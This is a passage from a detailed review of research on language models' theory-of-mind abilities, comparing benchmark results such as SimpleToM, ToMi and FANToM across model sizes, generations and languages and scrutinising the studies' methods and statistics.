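| OpenToM: GPT-oss | 35.1 | 35.9 | −0.8 | 26.2 |
| DynToM: Qwen | 30.5 | 37.8 | −7.3 | 38.5 |
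| DynToM: Llama | 29.6 | 15.9 | 13.7 | 26.8 |
| DynToM: GPT-oss | 16.6 | 11.7 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

The small gaps on OpenToM are weak evidence of whether models apply what they recognise, because the two kinds of question depend on different facts. You can misjudge Amir's feelings about the scarf and still know that he saw it leave the basket. In SimpleToM, by contrast, Mary's ignorance determines all three answers.

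Much of the large improvement on OpenToM, especially Qwen's, probably came from information about the story in the answered examples. These examples came from the same story as the question, and Saxena and colleagues note that they could contain relevant facts. With examples from other stories, Qwen's gain across the whole benchmark shrank from 19.9 points to 1.8, and Llama's from 13.9 to 6.0.

DynToM provides the best evidence that something besides recognition is missing. The researchers gave each model a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for every scene, so the models didn't have to work these out. Qwen still answered only 42.2% of all the questions correctly, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss 14.5%, where guessing would give about 14%. The table may also have been a poor way to present the information, since Llama did better with answered examples (32.6%).

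### Is it a failure of theory of mind?

To predict what Mary will do, a model needs to know both what she believes and that people who walk to a cashier with a can of chips usually pay for it. It could correctly identify what Mary doesn't know and still mispredict her action because it misjudged how shoppers behave. Saxena and colleagues define an applied question as one that requires knowledge of a mental state as well as contextual, commonsense or causal knowledge.

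Not knowing how shoppers behave is unlikely to explain most of the stronger models' behaviour errors. A reminder contains no information about supermarkets, yet it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy to 96.9%, so the model must already have known how shoppers behave. The explanation is more plausible for Llama 3.1 8B, which still got more than a third of its predictions wrong after a reminder.

It also applies more strongly to judgements. In one story, William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who can't see it invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The question is whether it is reasonable for the coworker to expect William to accept enthusiastically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to think about what each person was aware of, considered that the coworker might not know about the bite. It still answered "not reasonable", on the grounds that expecting enthusiasm without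 allowing for reasons to decline is wrong whether or not the coworker knew. That is a debatable view about manners, but under the answer key it counts as a failure to apply theory of mind.

The stories themselves may also mislead models. A two-sentence story that opens with mouldy chips gives a reader reason to expect the mould to matter, and the only answer option that mentions the mould is the one where Mary reports it. *SimpleToM* has no version in which the mould is irrelevant to both options, so the scores can't show whether models are drawn to the striking detail or fail to consider what Mary knows. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) also uses stories with a fact that a character cannot know, and argues that models find it harder to work out what the character's knowledge implies for their actions than to answer a direct question about that knowledge.

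People can also fail to use what they know about someone else's view. Gu and colleagues cite laboratory work in which participants following a director's instructions to pick up objects often choose one that the director can't see.

### From belief to action and back

If a model has a single account of how beliefs and desires produce actions, it should be able to use it both to predict actions from beliefs and desires and to infer beliefs and desires from actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two invented worlds that avoid the complications of etiquette and of everyday settings such as supermarkets.

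In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief, possibly wrong, about what is in each container, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o has to predict which container he will open. He should open the box because it is closer, unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds something he likes. There are nine combinations of beliefs, three of desires and nine of actual contents, and the researchers tested all 243 cases.

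Every situation in the first world has an exact counterpart in the second. In the second world, a visitor to a film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or both, and waiting takes the place of walking.

GPT-4o's predictions within each world were closer to a full model of beliefs, desires and costs than to any simpler rule, but its answers in one world matched poorly with its answers in the other.

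| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs, from the action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires, from the action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together, from the action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The figure for actions may sound worse than it is. Jason should open the box in 23 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire. Suppose a model got all 27 right in his world but recognised only one of the four exceptions in the film world. Its answers in the two worlds would agree 89% of the time, but their correlation would be only 0.47. However, only those four exceptions test beliefs and desires, since "always choose the nearer one" gives the right answer in the other 23.

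Muchovej and colleagues then compared the beliefs a model infers from actions with the actions it predicts from beliefs within each world. Suppose Jason likes apples, dislikes oranges and walks to the basket. A consistent model should infer that he thinks the box has only oranges. If a model instead infers that he thinks the box has apples, but also predicts that he would open the box if he believed that, its two answers conflict.

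The researchers measured this in two ways. The stricter test uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a belief given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the belief, multiplied by how likely the belief was beforehand. They used GPT-4o's own action predictions to calculate which beliefs and desires it should infer, then compared these with the ones it did infer. The other test gives GPT-4o an inferred belief or desire and checks whether it predicts the action that the belief or desire was meant to explain. This test is more lenient because several beliefs can explain the same action, and any of them passes.

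On both tests and in both worlds, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that the researchers required. They conclude that its predictions of actions are "unrelated" to its inferences about mental states. This conclusion is stronger than the lenient test supports, because falling short of near-perfect agreement doesn't mean there was none. The researchers also chose not to use human performance as the standard, so the results don't show how consistent people would be.

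The study tested one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, in November 2024. The researchers expect other models to do similarly, because language models have trouble recovering causal rules from statistical patterns, but they leave the question open. The test can be used on any model, but this result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Even in 2024, o1-preview scored 84.1% on SimpleToM behaviour questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.5%. GPT-4o also had to answer without the long reasoning that newer models can do first. But a newer model isn't necessarily better. In Chung and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI, got 49.7% of 891 SimpleToM questions right when it had to reply with an option label.

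### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model can also predict correctly what someone will do and then fail to act on that prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. SimpleToM's questions about what Mary knows and what she will do would both count as literal, because the model never has to act in response to her.

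Their simplest test is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always plays the same move. If that move is rock, the model only has to notice this and keep playing paper. A win scores 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. The researchers measured regret, which is how many points per round a player falls short of perfect play. Choosing at random gives a regret of 1.

| | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret in actual play | Regret if it had countered its own predictions |
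|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's move correctly more than nine times in ten but played only slightly better than chance. Showing a model the prediction before it moved did not solve the problem. Mixtral's regret was still 0.643 when the predictions it saw were 92.0% accurate. Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.238, nearly three times that of a simple program that had to learn the game from scratch.

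That last result also limits what the game shows about theory of mind. A player who already knows that the opponent will play rock only needs to pick paper, without inferring what the opponent is thinking. Riemer and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to reasoning over a long prompt containing payoffs and past rounds. Their broader point still stands, because a good score on prediction didn't guarantee sensible play. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing–doing gap.

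*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) reports a similar split in 16 models that handle images as well as text. Instructing them to reason at a particular order of belief did not reliably change how they acted. Most failed to give their partners coherent nonverbal signals, and the partners failed to act on the signals that were present.

A model can also act well while predicting poorly. Riemer and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Against an opponent that never changed its move, the model's regret was 0.074, slightly better than the simple program's, yet it predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves correctly. If it had countered its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.544. Against an opponent that responded to its moves, it did badly at both, with 38.6% of predictions correct and a regret of 0.906.

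## Does a correct answer survive a small change in the story?

A correct answer often does not survive a small change in the story. Language models have correctly predicted that a container's misleading label will fool someone, then predicted the same mistake when the person can see what is inside. Newer models handle many such changes better, but some reasoning models predict false beliefs too readily and answer incorrectly when the person's belief is true.

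Researchers can score matched versions of a story, such as the milk stories, together as one question set.

### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) tested models on 40 tasks of two kinds. In the first kind, a container has a misleading label. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label but can't see inside. The model completes a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. In the second kind, which resembles the marble test, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves it to a box. In the first version of the study, from February 2023, the InstructGPT model davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks.

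The character was mistaken in all of those stories, so a model could answer correctly by always predicting a mistake. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) altered two of the stories so that the original answer was no longer correct, but the model usually still gave it.

| What Ullman changed | Answer that no longer fits | Probability the model gave it |
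|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks it is in the first container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | The first container | 97% |
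| Mark has told John that he will move the cat | The first container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The first container | 99% |

The wording of the question mattered too. With the transparent bag, the model gave "chocolate" a much higher probability than "popcorn" when completing "She believes that the bag is full of". But when it completed a sentence about what Sam, delighted to have found the bag, loves eating, it gave popcorn 58% and chocolate 36%. In an earlier draft, Ullman had accidentally typed two spaces before "Sam finds the bag", and the extra space made chocolate the more likely answer to this question as well.

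Some of the altered stories are less clear than others. If Sam can't read, she has no reason to think the bag holds popcorn either. The cat stories still say that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which seems to conflict with the version in which Mark has told him.

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. If a program gets a hundred simple multiplications right but can't do 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply. Kosinski replies that eight examples based on two of the 40 tasks can't show how often a model fails. He adds that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency rather than because it lacks theory of mind.

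*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) gives some support to that explanation. It changed stories about transparent containers step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees such a container recognises what is in it. But that failure can't explain why davinci-003 expected Mark to be wrong about where a cat was when he had moved it himself.

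### Sixteen answers for one task

Kosinski later added true-belief controls and a much stricter rule. Each task now has a false-belief story and three versions in which the character is right. In the bag task, Sam looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her to ignore the label. In the cat task, John watches the move, Mark tells him about it, or Mark puts the cat back where it was. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate, or the basket and the box, in all four stories. That makes eight stories per task, each with one question about the facts and one about the character's belief.

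A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly. The 40 tasks contain 640 prompts in total. The abstract of the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), states the same rule as solving all eight scenarios. Someone choosing between the two words at random would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
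| davinci-002 (January 2022) | 5% |
| davinci-003 (November 2022) | 20% |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 20% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 75% |

Smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. The score for davinci-003 had dropped from 90% to 60% when Kosinski revised the original stories. Adding the controls removed most of its remaining apparent success, lowering the score to 20%. The controls lowered GPT-4's score less, from 95% to 75%.

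If errors were independent, a model that got about 90% of single answers right would solve 20% of the tasks, and one that got about 98% right would solve 75%.

Kosinski compares GPT-4's 75% with the performance of six-year-olds. The comparison is rough, because the children's figure comes from a meta-analysis of 178 studies and, as he notes, his rule is stricter than the usual one for people. His margin of error also looks too small. His 95% confidence interval of 66% to 84% is what a sample of 80 would produce, but a standard interval for 40 tasks is about 60% to 86%. He also reports that GPT-4 did significantly better on the container tasks (90%) than on the tasks in which something moves (60%), but with 20 tasks of each kind, the result of the same test is just short of significance.

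Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, accept that the controls rule out some simple rules of thumb but ask for further tests of other explanations, such as learned associations.

The controls also leave out the changes on which GPT-4 did worst. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's original stories wherever they fitted. In the stories where something moves, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right in the original wording. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on top of them, so it would have failed every pair made up of an original story and either of these versions. The much older davinci-002 got 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two alterations.

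Shapira and colleagues also calculated an all-correct score, which counts a version of a story as right only if the model answers every question about it correctly. Kosinski's rule requires this for all versions of the story. GPT-4 got 75% of single questions and 57% of stories right, slightly below davinci-003's 79% and 61%. On 30 ToMi stories that the researchers turned into sentence-completion tasks, davinci-003 was always right about where the object really was. It got 61.6% of first-order beliefs and 25.0% of second-order beliefs right, but got every question right in just 10.3% of stories.

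### Right about false beliefs, wrong about true ones

In one pair of stories from the same study, ChatGPT passed the harder version and failed the easier one. In the harder version, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly said that Natalie would look in box A. In the easier version, Natalie never leaves, but ChatGPT still chose box A and explained that she hadn't seen Michal move the ring.

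In 2025, Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in several reasoning models, using a version of ToMi with less formulaic wording. The last column gives the largest share of pairs a model could get entirely right if every false-belief question had a matching true-belief question.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average | Highest possible score for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 38.5 |
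| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 36.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.5 |

OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 64.0% with both low and high reasoning effort. With low effort, it did about equally well on false-belief and true-belief questions. With high effort, it was almost perfect on false beliefs but wrong about most true ones. Although o1-preview had a higher average than GPT-4o, it could have got at most 36.0% of pairs right, compared with at most 38.5% for GPT-4o.

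A model that tended to assume the character missed the move, and so named the old location, would get scores like o1-preview's. If it did this every time, it would average 50%, as would a model that always named the real location. In FANToM, a model that assumed people missed things would tend to say that they don't know about them, which fits the models' wrong "no" answers about people who had been present.

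*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that Llama-2 outperformed people at recognising faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up tests suggested that the model may simply have tended to assume that the speaker didn't realise the remark was hurtful, which is usually correct in such stories.

Chain-of-thought prompting pushed GPT-4o toward the same habit, raising its false-belief score by 37.5 points and lowering its true-belief score by 22.5. Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 shifted the same way, but by less. More reasoning doesn't always lower true-belief scores, since o1's rose from 37.0% at low reasoning effort to 49.0% at high effort.

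Not all models fail when the story changes. *CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 models with people. The models averaged 77.2% on false-belief stories and 89.2% on true-belief ones, while people scored above 98% on both. Between 16 and 34 of the models answered all 14 main questions correctly, depending on how the researchers presented the questions.

### Are ToMi's true-belief answers correct?

Errors in ToMi's answer key may explain part of the trade-off. For their audit of nested questions, You and colleagues wrote a program that works out the answers from who saw what, and compared its results with ToMi's key for 1,998 second-order questions. The two agreed on all 550 false-belief questions but on only 68.0% of the 1,448 true-belief ones. The ToMi labels are more likely to be at fault than the program, which matched 98.5% of the key for the location questions in ExploreToM.

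A model that reasoned exactly as the program does would score 100% on the false-belief questions and 68% on the true-belief ones. It would seem biased toward false beliefs even though its reasoning was sound.

Faulty labels probably don't explain all of o1-preview's errors. Its true-belief score was 36.0%, so 64.0% of its answers were marked wrong. If 32% of the labels were faulty, they could account for at most half of those errors. GPT-4o's 80.5% would be less impressive, because at least 12.5 points of it would come from agreeing with faulty labels. These are rough estimates, because the audit covered only second-order questions and Kim and colleagues used the reworded stories. Measuring the trade-off would require correcting the answer key and rescoring the same answers.

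### Does reasoning make answers more robust?

Newer models may have seen Ullman's stories in training, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones with the same kinds of alteration. In one, a see-through shoebox labelled "nike shoes" holds children's toys. In another, Jake, who can't read, comes to a road sign.

The published results cover seven alterations, with one story and two questions for each. An answer earned a full point if both the answer and the reasoning were right. It earned half a point if the reasoning came close, or if the model changed its answer when asked to explain. The table totals these scores.

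| Model | Points (of 14) | Alterations with full marks on both questions (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 9.5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 3 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 3 |
| Claude, thinking off | 7 | 1 |

Claude was the only model the researchers could test both with and without thinking. The gap between its two scores is wider when both answers about a story must be right than when one right answer earns half a point, because Claude without thinking often got only one right.

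de Haan and colleagues conclude that training models to reason makes them more reliable at finding answers that they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of theory-of-mind reasoning. One of their examples fits this well. Jake puts toys in a shoebox and writes "nike shoes" on it himself. Without thinking, Claude said that he believes it contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself. Claude also did about equally well with and without thinking on most of the standard tests in the study, so thinking mattered more when a story departed from the familiar pattern.

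The evidence for the broader conclusion is thin, because a three-point difference on 14 questions could depend heavily on the particular stories. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude with thinking turned off is not the base model Anthropic trained it from. The comparison therefore tests the effect of reasoning before answering rather than the effect of reasoning training.

The claim that no new ability has appeared relies mainly on an earlier study, which found that base models, given enough attempts, can solve the problems that reasoning models solve. De Haan and colleagues suggest applying that test to theory of mind by sampling a base model many times on each question. If the base model never produced the right answer, it would be hard to attribute the trained model's success to greater reliability alone.

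Nearly every model failed on two alterations, which show how much the results depend on wording. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. All five entries scored zero. The researchers suggest that models struggle because they can't picture the room, where anyone coming in would see the flower. But in Ullman's version John looks around the room, and the new version leaves this detail out. If the question is where Adu will look first, "on the chest" is a defensible answer.

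In another question, Jake is a shoe enthusiast who is delighted to find the box, and the prompt ends with "True/False?" DeepSeek R1 alternated between treating his delight as a fact in the story and treating it as the claim it had to judge.

On ToMi, reasoning often improved a model's score on either true or false beliefs at the expense of its score on the matched other kind, which is a reason to doubt that reasoning makes models robust in general. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) also reports that longer deliberation on theory-of-mind questions goes together with more failures, and that models often start from the listed options and look for a way to justify one. Harder questions could cause both the long reasoning and the errors, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that some of the extra thinking did harm.

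### The same story in another language

Translation leaves the facts of a story unchanged, so the right answer should stay the same. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents stories and conversations from ToMi, FANToM and NegotiationToM in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. GPT-4o made the first translations and people corrected them. The researchers also replaced names such as Kailey with numbered labels so that English names wouldn't affect the results.

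Researchers gave ten models the same questions in different languages and checked whether each model's answers agreed. On the FANToM material, answers to factual questions were mostly correct and agreed closely, while answers to belief questions were less accurate and agreed much less often. Larger models were more consistent about facts but not necessarily about beliefs.

Some of this difference follows from accuracy alone. Suppose a question has two options and a model's errors in two languages are unrelated. Its answers will agree about 90% of the time if it is 95% accurate in each language, but only half the time if it is 50% accurate. We would therefore expect lower agreement on belief questions from a model that is less accurate on them, even if language has no special effect on how it reasons about minds. However, Chan and colleagues report that accuracy and consistency rise together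 for facts but not for beliefs, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

Similar scores in two languages don't guarantee similar answers. Qwen 2.5 72B scored around 45% on the FANToM questions in every language, but it could have got different questions right in each. DeepSeek R1 scored 75.5% in English and 84.3% in Chinese, so it must have answered between 59.8% and 75.5% of the questions correctly in both languages. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.8% in English and 42.1% in Japanese, so it could have answered anywhere from 0.9% to 42.1% correctly in both.

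Chan and colleagues suggest two causes for the differences between languages. Some models reproduced parts of ToMi when prompted, so they may have learned its patterns in English and been unable to transfer them fully to other languages. Cultural references may also become harder to follow in translation, as happened with a FANToM conversation about festivals. A model could then give different answers in two languages because it understood the conversation differently, even if it reasoned about the speakers' beliefs the same way.

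## How does the gap differ across model sizes, families and generations?

Newer generations clearly do better. The best models of mid-2026 passed about two-thirds of the question sets in a rerun of FANToM. In 2023, GPT-4 passed about an eighth of them, or about a quarter when it wrote out its reasoning first. It's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from size, from a developer's methods or from reasoning before answering, because most published comparisons change several of these at once.

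### FANToM's All score from 2023 to 2026

The table gives percentages for All, the score that leaves out the free-response belief question. "Direct" means the researchers did not ask for reasoning, and "formatting" means they added instructions on how to lay out the answer.

| Year | Model | All | Prompt | Question sets | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Falcon, Mistral, Zephyr and Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) | 0.0–0.3 | Direct | About 700 | Software |
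| 2023 | GPT-4, June results | 12.3 | Direct | About 700 | Software |
| 2023 | GPT-4, June results | 26.6 | Chain of thought | About 700 | Software |
| 2023 | GPT-4, October results | 4.1 | Direct | About 700 | Software |
| 2023 | GPT-4, October results | 14.8 | Chain of thought | About 700 | Software |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 11.1 | Direct | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 40.7 | Chain of thought | About 53 | Software |
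| 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | Direct | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17.0 | Chain of thought | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | Direct | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | Chain of thought | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.0 | Direct | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.9 | Chain of thought | About 53 | Software |
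| 2025 | o1-preview | 44.4 | Formatting | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | o1, low / medium effort | 28.3 / 30.2 | Formatting | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | o1, high effort | 37.9 | Formatting | 29 or 58 | Software |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 37.9 | Formatting | 29 or 58 | Software |
| 2025 | o1-mini | 9.4 | Formatting | About 53 | Software |
| 2025 | o3-mini, low / medium / high effort | 0.0 / 1.9 / 1.9 | Formatting | About 53 | Software |
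| 2025 | QwQ 32B preview | 0.0 | Formatting | About 53 | Software |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 67.4 | Original questions | 174 | gpt-5.4-nano |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Above 60 | Original questions | 174 | gpt-5.4-nano |

The 2025 scores come from Kim and colleagues, who used 64 short conversations with 1,086 questions. Scores of 1.9%, 9.4%, 11.3% and 17.0% match 1, 5, 6 and 9 correct sets out of 53, which suggests that there were 53 question sets. The scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview fit 54 sets. A score of 37.9% is impossible with 53 or 54 sets but fits 11 out of 29 or 22 out of 58, so DeepSeek R1 and high-effort o1 may have answered a different selection of sets.

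The scores are imprecise because there are so few sets. The 95% confidence interval is about 29% to 54% for GPT-4o with chain of thought, and 23% to 56% for DeepSeek R1 if it answered 29 sets. A score of zero out of 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The data are enough to show that GPT-4o with chain of thought did better than o3-mini, but not to rank it against o1 or R1, or to show which level of effort suited o1 best. Kim and colleagues write that o1 did best on FANToM at low effort, but low effort comes last in the scores they list.

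Without chain of thought, OpenAI's models made no visible progress for well over a year. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in June 2023, GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.6% in 2024 results from FANToM's online repository, and GPT-4o scored 11.1% in the 2025 study. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models stayed near zero for three generations, scoring 0.3% (Llama-2), 0.5% (Llama 3) and 0.0% (Llama 3.3).

### The 2026 rerun

The rerun, posted on the forum LessWrong, is the only source of All scores above 60%. Its author made two main changes to the original set-up, using a sample of 174 of the benchmark's 870 question sets and replacing the marking software with gpt-5.4-nano.

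The write-up compares GPT-5.5's 67.4% with 12.3%, which it gives as the highest score in 2023. But 12.3% was GPT-4's score without chain of thought. GPT-4 scored 26.6% with chain of thought, which is a fairer baseline for models that can reason before they answer. Flan-T5-XL, a small model that Kim and colleagues trained on FANToM conversations, had already reached 53.7%.

The rerun's sample also differs from the one behind the 2023 figures. It includes both sets in which somebody missed the information and sets in which everyone heard it, in the benchmark's original mix. The 2023 scores cover only the first kind, which models pass much less often. If a fifth of the rerun's sets were of the easier kind and GPT-5.5 passed 90% of those, it would have passed about 62% of the harder ones. The improvement since 2023 would still be large, but a little smaller than it looks.

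Training data may also contribute, because FANToM has been public since 2023. Chung and colleagues, who used it in their own tests, say they can't rule out that models saw public benchmarks in training.

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's score is about 60% to 74%. (The score doesn't match a whole number of correct sets out of 174, since 117 would be 67.2% and 118 would be 67.8%, so a few sets may have dropped out.) The other three models scored between 60% and 67.4%, so the rerun gives little reason to prefer one developer's model to another's. The differences were much larger in 2025, when GPT-4o passed 22 sets with chain of thought and Qwen 2.5 72B passed one.

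Models still did much better when they chose between two descriptions of a belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something. Part of this difference is due to guessing, which gives the right answer half the time with two options but rarely produces a correct list. On the lists, models still scored well below the 2023 students.

The report on the rerun describes two kinds of mistake. One is the omniscient observer's error. In one conversation, Josue talks about how volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador changed his priorities. Nathaniel joins afterwards and describes a different life-changing experience. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew Josue's story, because Josue had told it to the group.

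The other mistake is excessive caution. In one conversation, Cheyenne, Jada and Cash are discussing support networks when Tatianna joins them and explains how she has used her difficulties to help other people. Cash hears Jada reply that this is turning a challenge into an opportunity. GPT-5.5 still required a more explicit statement before attributing the corresponding belief. The author found that this caution made models leave people off lists fairly persistently.

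In 2023 the models' lists more often included people who didn't know than left out people who did, though chain of thought shifted the errors towards leaving people out. The newer models may have shifted further that way, but the rerun's description doesn't give the error rates needed to compare them directly.

### GPT-4's scores changed under the same name

Some differences between generations are no larger than differences between tests of the same model. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 and reported two sets of results for the later one, version 0613.

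| | March version | June version, June results | June version, October results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, two choices | 39.0 | 73.3 | 68.4 |
| List: who can answer? | 34.7 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| List: who knows? | 18.2 | 36.4 | 21.9 |
| Yes/no: can this person answer? | 64.0 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Yes/no: does this person know? | 76.3 | 90.3 | 91.5 |
| Factual questions | 77.6 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| All | 0.6 | 12.3 | 4.1 |

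The All score for the June version fell by two-thirds in four months, from about 86 correct sets to about 29 out of roughly 700. That drop is far too large to put down to chance. The model's "who knows?" lists got much worse, but it got slightly better at factual questions and at one kind of yes/no question.

OpenAI may have changed the model behind the label, or the researchers may have run or marked the test slightly differently. The scores don't show which. Someone who tested "GPT-4" in 2023 could have reported an All score of 0.6%, 4.1% or 12.3%, so a ten-point difference between two named models, each tested once, is weak evidence that one generation is better than another.

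### Are larger models better?

Isolating the effect of size requires models that differ in little else. The 2023 results include two such pairs: Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion parameters, and Flan-T5 XL and XXL. Each of the four models scored close to zero on the All measure, so a difference between sizes can appear only in the scores for separate question types.

| | Belief, two choices | List: who can answer? | List: who knows? | Yes/no: can answer? | Yes/no: knows? | Factual questions |
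|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 43.9 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 52.4 | 56.4 | 33.5 |
| Falcon 40B | 54.3 | 19.1 | 10.8 | 59.4 | 72.2 | 50.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 30.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 22.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 27.3 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 22.9 |
| Mistral Instruct 7B | 27.6 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | 58.5 | 12.6 | 35.4 | 60.6 | 61.0 | 55.0 |

The larger Falcon was much better at finding facts in the conversation and better at most of the other questions, but not at listing who knew something. The larger Flan-T5 did no better than the smaller one on any question type in the table.

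Models of the same size can score very differently. Mistral and Zephyr both come from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, which their developers trained further in different ways. Zephyr's belief score is twice Mistral's, but its "who can answer?" list score is less than half of Mistral's.

The chain-of-thought results are less useful for comparing sizes. The scores for Mistral 7B and Llama-2 70B agree to within half a point on every measure, including the All score, although Llama-2 70B is ten times the size. The most likely reason is a copying error.

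Training can also outweigh size. The fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL has about three billion parameters but has a higher All score than any 2023 or 2025 model in the first table above. *OSCToM* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model, built for theory-of-mind questions, that got 76.0% on FANToM and beat some models three to four times its size. The 76.0% is ordinary accuracy, so it doesn't show how many whole sets the model got right. The same study claims a lead of 378 percentage points over an earlier system on FANToM, which is impossible for a percentage score, so its other figures need checking.

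The effect of size is even harder to see among frontier models. OpenAI's "mini" models are presumably smaller than the models they accompany, but they may also differ in training. QwQ 32B is smaller than Qwen 2.5 72B and had reasoning training that the larger model didn't have. Both scored zero on direct questions, so comparing them doesn't show whether smaller size hurts or reasoning training helps.

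### Newer versions of small models

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compares successive Llama, Phi and Mistral models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. It uses 160 behaviour questions from SimpleToM, the benchmark that includes Mary and the mouldy chips. In one, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her trolley, unaware that the maker has recalled it. The paper labels half of the questions "Sally-Anne" and the other half, in which someone has misled the person, "deception". It adds 20 reading questions that don't involve anyone's beliefs, such as where a stethoscope was at the beginning of a story.

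Each question had two options, A and B. The researchers measured the probability a model gave to the correct letter, as a share of its total for both letters, rather than asking it to write an answer. A score of 0.5 means the model had no preference on average. The table adds the published effects of later training to the scores of the original models.

| | Reading | "Sally-Anne" | "Deception" |
|---|---|---|---|
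| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
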